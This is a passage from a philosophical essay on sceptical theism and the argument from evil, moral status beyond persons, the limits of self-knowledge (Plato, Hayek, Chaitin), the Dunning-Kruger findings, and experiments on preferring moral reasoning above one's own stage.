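Some people reject premise 1 because they think they know of such a good. For example, it might be good for the world to run on regular laws, which would mean that fires burn whatever is in them.

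Premise 4 is also less obvious than it looks. In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy imagine a great good that requires an endless series of evils. A perfect being could prevent the first evil, or the first thousand, and the rest of the series would still be endless. To keep the good, it has to stop somewhere, but wherever it stops, it could have prevented one more evil. They therefore restrict their own version of the argument to evils whose prevention would improve the world in a way that isn't arbitrary.

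A believer can also reverse the argument. If she is confident for other reasons that there is a perfect being, she can conclude that some good justifies the fawn's suffering, even if she has no idea what it is. Almeida and Oppy don't dispute this reasoning, but they disagree with sceptical theists, who attack premise 2 and claim that the limits of human understanding alone are enough to defeat the argument.

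Wykstra (1984) gave the best-known version of this attack in *The Humean Obstacle to Evidential Arguments from Suffering*. Wykstra's rule is that we can say something appears to be absent only if things would probably look different to us if it were present. If you look in the fridge and see no milk, you can conclude that there isn't any, but you can't conclude that a needle is clean because you see no germs on it, since it would look the same either way. Critics say the rule has odd results, and Perrine defends a version of it against them in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*.

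Wykstra thinks that Rowe breaks this rule. He suggests that our wisdom may compare to God's as a month-old baby's does to its parents'. A baby can't understand why its parents let a doctor stick a needle in it, so we shouldn't expect to understand why God lets a fawn burn. Philosophers now call reasoning like Rowe's a "noseeum" inference, after an American name for midges that are too small to see. Rowe replied that when a child has to suffer for reasons it can't understand, loving parents stay with it and comfort it, but many people suffer terribly without any sense that God is with them.

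Wykstra at first went further and said that suffering shouldn't reduce anyone's confidence in God at all. Almeida and Oppy ask us to imagine discovering a billion other inhabited planets in our galaxy where everyone lives in unrelieved misery, for no reason that anyone can think of. It is hard to believe that this would be no evidence whatsoever. They explain why with Bayes' theorem, which tells us how far to change our minds when we learn something new. Let R be the claim that no good justifies the suffering, and let F be our failure to find one. Then:

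Pr(R | F) = Pr(R) × Pr(F | R) / Pr(F)

If no such good exists (R), we are certain not to find one (F), so Pr(F | R) is 1. Our failure therefore makes R more likely, unless we were bound to fail whether or not such a good exists, in which case Pr(F) is also 1.

Suppose we start out thinking that R is as likely as not, and that we would have a 50% chance of finding a justifying good if one existed. Failing to find one then raises the probability of R from 50% to about 67%. If our chance of finding one were only 1%, the probability would rise to just over 50%. So Wykstra's baby analogy can show that the evidence is very weak, but not that there is none. Wykstra withdrew the stronger claim in 1996.

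Michael Bergmann (2001) challenges premise 2 without claiming it is false. He says we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of the goods there are, and that the same is true of evils and of the ways a good can depend on someone permitting an evil. Our sample may be as poor as that of the selfish man, who knows only money, comfort and praise. William Alston, another sceptical theist, adds that we may not grasp even familiar goods well enough to judge how valuable they are.

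### Whether doubt about unknown goods stops us from acting

Almeida and Oppy object that this much doubt would leave us unable to decide what to do. Suppose the selfish man's neighbour sees someone attacking a child and could easily stop him. If she spelled out her reasoning, it might go like this:

1. I have a strong reason to stop the attack.
2. I have found no stronger reason not to.
3. So there is no stronger reason not to.
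4. So I ought to stop it.

She infers 3 from 2 in the same way that Rowe infers that there is no such good from the fact that he sees none. If she can't tell whether the goods she knows of are representative of all goods, she can't tell whether some unknown good depends on her not helping, and it is hard to see how she can conclude that she ought to help. Philosophers call this the moral paralysis objection.

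People normally avoid paralysis by ignoring remote possibilities. Almeida and Oppy point out that the result of the next election could conceivably depend on whether you have Weetbix for breakfast, and that a cleverer being might see how. You can still have the Weetbix because you think such a connection is extremely unlikely. If you refused to say how likely it was, you couldn't ignore it, and you would have no better way to choose your breakfast than tossing a coin.

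The objection applies to atheists too. Maitzen's *Agnosticism, Skeptical Theism, and Moral Obligation* describes how Daniel Howard-Snyder tries to answer it by defending only the sceptical half of sceptical theism, which he calls Agnosticism. A person could accept that half without believing in God, and would still have to explain why the neighbour should help the child.

Sceptical theists might reply that God and the neighbour are in different positions. For the good of the community, parents may send their daughter to a local school where she won't be entirely happy, but a stranger may not send her there. God, on this view, may have similar rights over us. Almeida and Oppy answer that this is a difference in goods we know about. If unknown goods might justify God in standing by, we would need a reason to think they couldn't justify the neighbour in doing the same.

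Bergmann suggests that unknown goods might not affect a person's duties. She has a duty to help because of what she knows, and a good she has never heard of can't give her a competing duty. Almeida and Oppy reply that it might still give her *permission* not to help, since people can have rights they don't know about.

In 2005, Bergmann and Michael Rea added that believers have another reason to protect the innocent, because they think God has commanded it. Almeida and Oppy's *Reply to Bergmann and Rea* applies the same doubt to the command. If God may have unknown reasons to permit a child's murder, God may also have unknown reasons to command something that people have stronger reasons not to do. Believers also have to decide when the command applies. Nobody thinks God wants them to drag a dentist away from her patient, since the pain she causes leads to a greater good. Believers who can't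 tell whether an attack will also lead to a greater good therefore can't tell whether the command applies to it.

Bergmann and Rea also have a reply that doesn't mention God. They say that the neighbour needn't rule out a hidden reason against helping. It is enough that she has a strong reason to help, has found no reason not to, and has no prospect of finding one before she has to decide. For all she knows, the child will grow up to destroy the world, but she may still have a duty to protect him. Almeida and Oppy agree that she may *have* the duty, but they deny that she can reasonably believe she has it unless she is willing to say that such a disaster is unlikely.

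Almeida and Oppy illustrate how ignorance can affect a decision by describing someone who badly wants to cross a floor but won't estimate whether the boards are rotten. If the boards break, he will fall to his death. They think neither crossing nor staying would be irrational.

The floor differs from the attack because the man knows which choice carries the hidden danger, since he can fall only if he crosses, while the neighbour doesn't know which choice would secure the hidden goods. One unknown good might depend on her staying out of the attack, and another might depend on her stepping in. If she has no more reason to expect the first than the second, the two possibilities cancel out, and she can decide based on what she does know.

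Suppose that stopping the attack is worth 1 as far as she can tell, and that unknown goods and evils are equally likely to add 10 to that or subtract 10 from it. Then stopping it will make things either 11 better or 9 worse. On average it makes them 1 better, so she should do it. But there is a 50% chance that things would turn out better if she didn't, and a being who could see the unknown goods might know that this was one of those times. So it may be true that she ought to help even though it is quite likely that it would be best if nobody did.

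This is probably the best reply to the moral paralysis objection, but it works only if the neighbour judges that unknown goods are equally likely to lie on either side, and Bergmann's argument depends on our being unable to make such judgments. The reply also partly supports Rowe's argument. If God weighed each case separately, then at these odds God would intervene about half the time, and people would presumably have noticed so many forest fires going out by themselves. A sceptical theist would have to say that the same unknown good explains why God doesn't intervene in all or nearly all of these cases.

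On this reply, a higher good can also matter to the selfish man's decisions once somebody tells him about it. While he knows nothing about higher goods, the possible reasons to change his life and to leave it alone cancel out. When his neighbour tells him that he is missing something by never visiting anyone in hospital, he has some evidence about where to find a higher good, and the reasons no longer cancel out.

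In *Reasonable Action, Dominance Reasoning, and Skeptical Theism*, Perrine offers believers a different reply. He thinks the objection confuses goods that require an evil to occur with goods that require only that God permit it. A teacher may keep quiet about a pupil's mistake so that a classmate can correct it, which gives the classmate no reason to keep quiet. Similarly, God might leave it to the neighbour to stop the attack because it is good for people to be responsible for one another, and she would fulfil that responsibility by stopping it. So a reason for God to stand by needn't be a reason for her. But if she knows nothing about the goods, she can't tell which kind they are.

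More recently, the debate has turned to how this doubt affects belief in God. Simek's *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* discusses a 2025 argument by Climenhaga. Some sceptical theists say that we can't tell how likely the evils we see would be if God existed. Climenhaga argues that, if they are right, we also can't tell how likely it is that God exists, given those evils.

Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose a woman begins by thinking that God is as likely to exist as not, and that these evils would have a 50% chance of occurring if there were no God. If God would certainly permit them, the probability that God exists rises to 67%. If God would certainly prevent them, it falls to zero. If she has no idea how likely God would be to permit them, she should have no idea where the probability lies between zero and 67%. Simek finds Climenhaga's argument convincing. If it is correct, sceptical theists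 can protect belief in God from Rowe's argument only by giving up their confidence that God exists.

### Whether anything could matter more than a person

James's scientists strapped a dog, not a person, to the board, presumably because they thought people matter more. Philosophers use the term "moral status" for how much a being matters for its own sake, including how far others may harm it to benefit someone else. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a woman and use her organs to save five others, but many would let scientists kill a dog to save five people. If there were beings as far above us as we are above dogs, they might be entitled to treat us the same way.

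Having a higher moral status is different from enjoying higher goods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that enhanced humans might have values we can't appreciate. That wouldn't by itself make them matter more than us, just as a woman who loves opera doesn't matter more than a man who can't stand it.

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. He treats personhood as a threshold. Roughly, persons are beings who can respond to reasons and answer to one another for what they do. Some do this much better than others, but everyone who can do it has the same status. Similarly, a juror has to be able to follow the evidence, but the cleverest juror still has only one vote. On this view, a being a thousand times as intelligent as us would be a person with the same moral status as ours.

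Most people don't think a person's moral status depends on how much they can understand. People with a permanent mental age of nine, to use Nagel's example, will never understand Maxwell's equations, but few of us would say that they matter less than physicists do.

Jeff McMahan is less sure that moral status stops rising at personhood. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he takes seriously the possibility that people with greatly enhanced minds would matter more than we do. People usually explain why they matter more than dogs by citing mental capacities such as self-awareness or the ability to plan a life, and these capacities come in degrees. It would be suspiciously convenient for us if greater capacities raised a being's status only up to the level humans happen to have reached.

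Buchanan can reply that the capacity to answer to others lets a being enter a certain relationship, and that a being is either in that relationship or not. This explains why greater intelligence might add nothing to a person's status. But there might be a further relationship that we cannot enter, just as dogs cannot enter ours.

It is hard to say what a higher moral status than a person's would be, since persons may already have a right not to be sacrificed for others. But many people think this right has limits. Suppose it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save a thousand, but permissible to save a million. A being might have a higher status than a person if it would be wrong to kill that being even to save a million people. We would still need to explain what entitles a being to that protection.

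Wykstra's rule also applies if nobody can say what would entitle a being to a higher status. That failure is strong evidence that nothing would only if we would probably have thought of the answer had there been one. A dog has no idea what it is to answer to others for its actions. If dogs did philosophy without that idea, they might conclude that no status could be higher than that of a creature that feels pain. Our own failure may be no better as evidence. It is still weak evidence against a higher status, unless we were certain to fail, and it isn't evidence that one exists.

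Buchanan's argument is better than an appeal to our failure to imagine something higher. On his account, persons have their status because they can answer to one another, and the account implies that having more of this capacity wouldn't raise their status. Status could then have a ceiling that persons have already reached, as skill at noughts and crosses does. The dogs' argument would need an explanation of why nothing but pain could matter, and we know that any such explanation would be wrong. We can examine Buchanan's account without imagining any higher being, by asking whether answering to one another is what makes persons matter.

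Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), argues that Buchanan hasn't ruled out beings who matter more than persons, or the danger that creating them would harm ordinary people. Our own status might stay the same but protect us less, because the new beings could have claims that outweighed ours. A dog's pain didn't start to matter less when humans appeared, but humans still experimented on dogs in laboratories. Douglas's own answer is that creating the new beings needn't make the overall distribution of protection any worse, because they would have more protection from harm themselves. That may be true, but it wouldn't comfort the people who lost out.

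None of this gives us a reason to defer to anyone who merely claims a higher status. Aristocrats and slave owners have claimed to matter more than other people by nature, and they were wrong. If another being made the same claim, we could fairly ask which of its capacities justified it. It might reply that we couldn't understand the answer, and that might be true, but we would have no way to check.

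## What a mind can know of its own limits

A person who can't check what a superior being tells him might still hope to know where his own understanding ends. He could then rely on himself up to that point and ask for help beyond it. In Plato's *Charmides*, the Athenian Critias argues that the virtue of temperance consists in knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A temperate person, he says, knows what he knows and what he doesn't, and can judge other people's knowledge in the same way.

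Socrates doubts that anyone can have knowledge of what they know and don't know. He compares it to a kind of sight that sees itself and other kinds of sight but no colours, which nobody has. He admits that comparisons like this don't settle the matter, so he supposes that such knowledge is possible and asks what good it would do.

Socrates says that people know health through medicine and harmony through music. Someone who had only knowledge about knowledge could tell that he knew something, but not what he knew. He also couldn't tell a real doctor from a pretender, because he would need to know medicine to judge whether the doctor's statements about disease were true and the treatments right. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can recognise a doctor.

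That seems too strong, because patients can count recoveries. If one doctor lost two of the last twenty people with a certain fever and another lost twelve, a patient who knows no medicine has good reason to choose the first. He can do this because he already knows that recovering is better than dying.

The selfish man can't judge his neighbour as easily as he could judge a doctor by whether patients survive. He can watch how her life goes, but she is poorer than he is and spends some of her nights in hospital corridors, so by his standards she is failing. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to identify a moral expert.

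Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates imagines a city where nobody gets away with pretending to be a pilot, a doctor or a general. Its people would be healthier and safer and have better shoes. But he doubts they would be happy without also knowing good and evil.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no mind can have complete knowledge of itself, whatever use it might be. The argument of Hayek (1952), in *The Sensory Order*, runs roughly as follows:

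1. To explain something is to build a model of it, which means classifying its parts together.
2. Anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.
3. No mind is more complex than itself.
4. So no mind can fully explain itself.

Hayek supports the second premise with a counting argument. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which someone classifies it, and a classifier's complexity by the number of different responses it can give. Suppose a machine sorts fruit by whether it is red, whether it is ripe and whether it is large. Each fruit falls under three headings, but there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of fruit, so the machine needs eight responses. With ten headings, it would need 1,024.

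But these numbers measure different things. The three headings describe one fruit, while the eight responses cover every fruit the machine might encounter. The same distinction applies to Hayek's own example of a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many. The machine also has a length, and it could measure another machine exactly like itself.

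Hayek's better version of the argument is that there are more ways to sort things than there are things to sort. Eight kinds of fruit can be divided between two bins in 2^8 = 256 ways, so there could be 256 different two-bin machines, and a machine with only eight responses couldn't give a different response to each of them. That is true, but a mind that wants to understand itself has to model only one mind, not distinguish every mind it might have been. Programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text, so a thing can at least produce a full description of itself.

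The meaning of "fully" also matters, because Hayek distinguishes explaining the principle on which something works from explaining it in detail. People understand how waves form, but they will probably never predict the exact shape of a particular wave. He thinks people can explain the principle on which their own minds work, but not the details. He allows that they might build a machine that reproduces what a brain does and predicts how it will act, much as they build calculators to solve problems they haven't solved themselves. If so, the limit applies only to what a mind can do unaided.

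If Hayek is right, a lesser mind can't explain a greater one in detail either. But the selfish man doesn't need to predict everything his neighbour will do to see why she values her friends. She understands friendship herself without being able to predict everything she will do.

### What a formal theory can't prove

Hayek regarded the mind's inability to explain itself as a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) points out. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published a related theorem that is closer to Hayek's subject because it concerns complexity.

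Chaitin measures the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the strings have a complexity below n − 10.

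Nearly all long strings are complex, but it is hard to prove that any particular one is. Chaitin showed that every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic has a bound, L, such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

To see why, imagine a program that goes through the theory's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 20,000, then prints that string. Suppose the program's instructions take up 10,000 bits, and writing the number 20,000 takes another 15. If the program ever finished, its 10,015 bits would have printed a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. So if the theory is consistent, it contains no such proof.

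People can know some things about what is more complex than they are. The theory can prove many other facts about a complex string, such as that it contains an even number of 1s. It can also prove that most strings are complex, by the counting argument above. A woman who tosses a fair coin a million times can be more than 99.9% sure that the results form a string with a complexity of at least 999,990, even if she can't prove it.

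The theorem therefore limits what people can *prove* about the complexity of strings, which is different from their worth. The woman's coin tosses are about as complex as a million tosses can be, and they are no use to anybody. People also don't derive the superiority of friendship over flattery from axioms. They rely on experience, argument and each other's word, and the theorem doesn't undermine any of these.

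### Checking and finding

Arithmetic is also somewhat encouraging, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8051. If she divides by each prime number in turn, she will succeed on the twenty-third attempt. A cleverer person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A schoolchild who would never have noticed this can still confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

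In other areas, too, people can judge what they can't do themselves. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, mention basketball coaches who understand the game but can't dunk, and art appraisers who can evaluate fine calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it. If values were like this, the selfish man might recognise a higher one when his neighbour showed it to him, even if he could never have found it himself.

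But judging higher values this way would require a test equivalent to multiplication. The child can use multiplication because she already knows how to do it and agrees with the cleverer person on what would make an answer right. Wrong answers also fail the test. If somebody told her the numbers were 83 and 87, she would get 7221 and reject them.

An argument can come fairly close to this when the higher value is a better justified standard. The man who believes in blood feuds might never have thought of a court himself, but he can check his cousin's reasoning step by step, starting from his own belief that nobody judges fairly in his own case. A bad argument could fail this test, for example if it assumed that insults never matter, because the man would notice that he doesn't believe that.

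A good like friendship is harder to check. The neighbour could predict that if the selfish man visits his brother in hospital every week for three months, he will end up wanting to go, and he can find out whether she is right. But an opium seller could make a similar prediction about his opium, and he would be right too. A correct prediction of this kind shows that someone knows how people come to want a thing, but it doesn't show that the thing is worth wanting.

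She might do better to predict a change he already cares about, such as being less afraid of growing old. If she is right, he has learned that friendship is good by his own standards. But he may still miss most of what makes friendship better than flattery, since he has only measured how useful it is to him.

If a good requires a sense we lack, we might not even be able to tell that another being enjoys it. The being could impress us by factoring enormous numbers, and we could check every answer. But this would only show that it was very good at factoring, because, as Socrates says of doctors, we have to test a skill on its own subject.

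### People who don't know how badly they have done

Kruger and Dunning think that in grammar and logic, unlike in basketball, a person needs the same knowledge to give a correct answer as to recognise one. Someone who lacks that knowledge will make mistakes and not notice them. They tested this in four studies of students at Cornell University, who took a test and then estimated how they compared with other students. The table shows the average results, in percentiles, for students who scored in the bottom quarter. A percentile of 50 is average.

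| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile of bottom quarter | Their estimate of their ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how funny jokes are | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 55 |

The right answers for the jokes were the average ratings of seven professional comedians. Kruger and Dunning left out an eighth, whose ratings didn't agree with the others'. The other tests had definite answers, so their results don't depend on whether anyone can be wrong about what is funny. On the logical reasoning test, the weakest students thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, on average, but had answered 9.6.

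Kruger and Dunning ran the study that bears most directly on higher values four to six weeks after the grammar test. They invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. They gave each student five tests that classmates had completed, explained that these covered the range of scores in the class, and asked how many answers each classmate had got right. Then they showed the students their own tests again and asked them to reconsider how well they had done.

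The grades the strong students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. The strong students had assumed that their classmates were doing about as well as they were. When they saw otherwise, they raised their estimate of where their score ranked from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual rank in the 89th. The weak students saw many answers better than their own but didn't lower their estimates. Their average estimate went from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance.

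The correlation was still positive, at 0.37, so the weak students had some idea of which tests were better, though nobody had given them the correct answers. The groups were also small, and the difference between them was only just statistically significant. Like the weak students, the selfish man might have some idea that his neighbour understands friendship better than most people, without thinking any less of his own understanding.

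The last study is more encouraging. In each puzzle, students saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other." They had to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule. Here the answer is A and 4, because either could break it. The students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10, but thought they had solved 5.5.

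Kruger and Dunning then gave half the students about ten minutes of training in this kind of reasoning. Among the weakest students, those who had the training lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. Those who spent the time on an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. So the weak students could recognise their mistakes after they learned how to solve the puzzles, but by then they no longer lacked the skill.

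Kruger and Dunning accept that people sometimes know their limits. Most people, for example, realise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. People overrate themselves only when they know enough to come up with an answer. A man who had never heard of friendship might admit that he knew nothing about it. The selfish man is more likely to overrate his understanding of it, because he has business partners whom he calls his friends.

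### Whether the effect is a statistical illusion

Critics argue that statistics alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose every student ignored the test and guessed that they were in the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. The weakest students would appear to know themselves least, even though no student's guess reflected any self-knowledge.

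Real students do better than that, but their estimates still match their scores only loosely. Some also land in the bottom quarter because they were unlucky. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes the related criticism that the effect is the gap between people's estimates and their scores. Plotting this gap against the scores uses the scores twice, which tends to produce a pattern even with random numbers.

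Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They replied that if chance were the whole explanation, the top quarter would have misjudged themselves by as much as the bottom quarter, and they hadn't. But this reply isn't enough, because people's general tendency to think they are above average would also make the errors lopsided, as the example of the 65th percentile shows.

The grading and training results are better evidence. The grading study compared the marks students gave other people with those people's scores, so errors in judging themselves couldn't have produced the difference. And if the weakest students had overestimated themselves only because their scores happened to be low, ten minutes of training after the test shouldn't have changed their estimates.

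Later tests have had mixed results. In one, described in a Social Science Space article by one of the critics, Ed Nuhfer and his colleagues gave students 25 questions on science and asked them to mark each answer "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". Of the students in the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9% significantly underestimated themselves. The rest, nearly 80%, judged their scores fairly well. These figures depend on how large an error has to be to count as significant, but they suggest that most weak students aren't oblivious.

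Chess gives a cleaner test, because players have official ratings based on many games. UCLA Anderson Review reports a preregistered study in which players knew their own ratings and what the ratings meant, but were still overconfident, especially the weaker ones. Dunning appears to discuss the same study in a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), where he says that players thought their ratings were too low by up to 180 points on average. By the usual formula, a player who was 180 rating points stronger than an opponent would win about 74% of the points in their games. Some of these players may have been right, since ratings lag behind for people who are improving quickly, but they can't all have been, because each point one player wins is a point that another player loses.

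*Dunning–Kruger effect*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that many critics accept that weak performers tend to overestimate themselves, and dispute only whether lack of skill is the cause. If weak performers overestimate themselves only because everyone does, the selfish man might correct his opinion of himself by being a little more modest. If he lacks what he needs to recognise a better answer, modesty will lead him to seek advice but won't help him judge whose to take.

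### Failing to recognise better judgment in others

Dunning's *On Identifying Human Capital* describes the problem of the flawed evaluator. People who judge expertise usually have flawed expertise themselves, so they fail to recognise other people's genius and superior ideas as well as their own incompetence.

Suppose a man answers 10 of 20 grammar questions correctly, then uses his own answers to mark an expert's perfect test. They agree on only 10 questions, so he gives her 10 out of 20. He gives full marks to someone who made exactly the same mistakes as he did. He believes each of his answers, so he isn't being vain when he ranks that person above the expert. He would rank them the same way even if he had got 19 of the questions right.

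Real people aren't this rigid, because they are surer of some answers than of others and can give way on the ones they doubt. Someone marking a test with better answers than his own may also find a reason he hadn't thought of. The selfish man could still be nearly this rigid if he is equally sure of all his values. He will count it as a mistake every time his neighbour gives up money for a friend, and the more she does it, the worse he will think her judgment is. Psychologists have directly tested whether people respond this way to moral arguments better than their own.

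People also get little warning of what they have missed. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a grid of letters. Some participants got grids with many more words than others did. When participants rated their performance, they did not consider the words they had missed, presumably because they did not know how many there were. Once the experimenters told them the number, they readily took it into account.

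In another experiment, psychology graduate students looked for flaws in the methods of four studies. They too judged their own performance without taking into account the flaws they had missed. After the researchers pointed these out, the students thought less of their skills, except for the skills they used in their own research. That exception is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change the selfish man's values. He might admit that he has overlooked things in other people's lives and still be sure that he hasn't overlooked anything in his own.

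Learning a little about a subject can make the problem worse. In his talk, Dunning describes students who had just taken a course in psychology and law. 83% of them claimed some knowledge of concepts the researchers had made up, far more than in a comparison class. But he also reports that people who know more about science are somewhat better at recognising true statements about it and much better at rejecting false ones. If values are similar, the selfish man may learn to reject bad accounts of friendship before he can recognise a good one.

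He would also have to want to learn. Dunning and his colleagues tested business students' emotional intelligence, told them their results, and offered them a book on improving it at half price. Of the students in the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of those in the bottom quarter. Dunning attributes this to ego. The low scorers may also have distrusted the test or thought emotional intelligence wasn't worth paying to improve.

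## Experiments on moral reasoning above one's own stage

In the 1960s, psychologists found that children often preferred moral arguments more advanced than their own, even when they couldn't explain what those arguments meant. If the children had judged arguments only by their own reasoning, as a man might mark an expert's grammar test by his own answers, they would always have preferred arguments like their own.

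### Kohlberg's stages

In these experiments, "more advanced" means higher on a scale that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) began to develop in the 1950s. He described moral dilemmas to people and asked them what someone should do and why. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz needs a drug that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer. The chemist who discovered it charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the chemist won't lower it or let him pay the rest later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

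Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasoning into six stages. At Stage 1, people judge an action by whether it leads to punishment, and at Stage 2 by whether it serves their own needs. At Stage 3, they want to do what the people around them expect of a good person, and at Stage 4 they want to uphold the law and the social order. At Stage 5, they judge whether the laws themselves respect people's rights and agreements. At Stage 6, they follow universal principles of conscience, even when the law conflicts with them.

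One person might say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he would go to prison (Stage 1). Another might say he shouldn't because society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever they had a good reason (Stage 4). A third might say that he should, because his wife's right to live matters more than the chemist's right to his property (Stage 5). The stage depends only on the reason. *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning* (Stevens, 1977) gives the example of a child who says that a husband should steal to save his wife because otherwise she won't like him any more. The child agrees with the third person about what to do, but for a much less advanced reason.

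If Kohlberg is right, the standards at higher stages are better justified. The selfish man, who asks what he would get out of everything, reasons mostly at Stage 2. A man who avenges insults because his relatives expect it is at about Stage 3.

### Preferring reasons one can't explain

Stevens describes an early experiment by Elliot Turiel (1966) with 44 boys in the seventh grade. Turiel identified each boy's main stage of moral reasoning, then presented some boys with arguments one stage below their own, some one stage above, and some two stages above. A control group heard no arguments. When he interviewed the boys again, the arguments one stage above had influenced them most and those two stages above had influenced them least. With so few boys in each group, chance may explain some of the difference.

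In 1969, James Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg tested children's understanding of moral statements separately from their preference for them. The children, aged about 10 to 12 and 13 to 14, rated statements from different stages, and the researchers checked whether they could explain them. By Stevens's account, the children consistently rated statements one stage below their own as worse than their own reasoning, and those one stage above as better. But children who preferred statements one stage above their own seemed to understand them only 43% of the time, and those who preferred statements two stages above, 28% of the time.

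So more often than not, these children ranked an argument above their own without understanding it. Other researchers found much the same. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) cite Walker, de Vries and Bichard's (1984) summary of the early experiments. People generally preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own.

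Walker and his colleagues worried that the higher-stage statements might be hard to paraphrase just because their language was harder, and complained that earlier researchers had left out some of the stages. In their own experiment, they asked people to choose between pairs of statements drawn from five stages, and allowed for the difficulty of the language. People still preferred the higher-stage statements. But Rest (1973) got no clear result when he asked 47 people to rank statements from all six stages, which Boom and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

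Boom and colleagues find it puzzling that anyone can paraphrase reasoning above their own stage. Part of the explanation is probably how Kohlberg measured stages. He gave people credit only for reasons they came up with and could explain, and people recognise more than they can produce. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, point out that recalling your telephone number from ten years ago is harder than picking it out of a list of five.

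People reason at more than one stage. Stevens explains that typically at least half of a person's answers belong to one stage and most of the rest to the stages next to it. Thoma (2023) describes moral growth as a gradual shift in which people come to rely less on simpler ideas and more on complex ones. So someone "at" Stage 3 has probably already given a few Stage 4 answers, and it isn't surprising if they understand others. It is more surprising that some children preferred statements two stages above their own.

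Two experiments that Rest and colleagues mention suggest different explanations for this. In the first, people could tell which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution. A child might similarly sense that an argument deals with some difficulty in her own reasoning, even if she can't say what it is. In the second, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed people irregular shapes so briefly that they weren't aware of seeing them. Later, people liked these shapes better than new ones but couldn't say why. Children hear adults talk about laws and rights long before they understand either, so they might prefer arguments that use these words just because the words sound familiar.

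If the first explanation is right, the children partly grasped the rank of a standard they couldn't yet justify, much as Scheler thought people could sense that a value was higher without feeling it. If the second is right, they grasped nothing about its rank and would have been just as impressed by a worse but familiar argument.

### How people distort higher arguments

Psychologists have also studied how people misunderstand moral arguments by testing what they remember of them. Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall*, asked people to read stories and newspaper articles containing arguments from several stages, then recall what they had read. In one story, a woman's best friend asks her to trespass to protest the production of an inhumane weapon. In another, a poor woman with three children must decide whether to keep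 money an insurance company paid her by mistake.

The participants were 37 undergraduates, 34 students at a Lutheran seminary, and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science. The undergraduates were best at recalling the low-stage arguments and the graduate students at recalling the high-stage ones, with the seminarians in between. People who scored higher on a test of moral judgement also recalled more of the highest-stage arguments, even after the researchers allowed for age and education.

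Participants also "recalled" arguments that were not in the texts, and these came from every stage. Narvaez had found in 1998 that everyone did this, but that people with higher scores invented more high-stage arguments. People seem to fill the gaps in an argument with reasons of the kind they already use. If the selfish man's neighbour tells him that friends don't keep track of favours, he might remember her saying that friends always pay each other back in the end.

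However, people also distort what is merely unfamiliar. *Moral Text Comprehension* describes an experiment in which people read about events in another culture, including a man who gets on a bus by the rear door. Readers from a different background remembered the story less accurately, although getting on at the rear is no more advanced than getting on at the front. The graduate students may likewise have remembered the high-stage arguments because they had spent years studying similar ones, though this explanation fits less well with the result that remained after the researchers controlled for education.

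People can also give a poor account of a view because they disagree with it. Nisan and Koriat (1989), in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right*, asked 49 high school pupils aged 16 and 17 what someone ought to do in each of ten dilemmas. Four weeks later, they told the pupils what the person had decided in eight of the dilemmas. Half of these decisions matched what the pupil had recommended, and half were the opposite. The pupils had to give the best justification they could for each decision.

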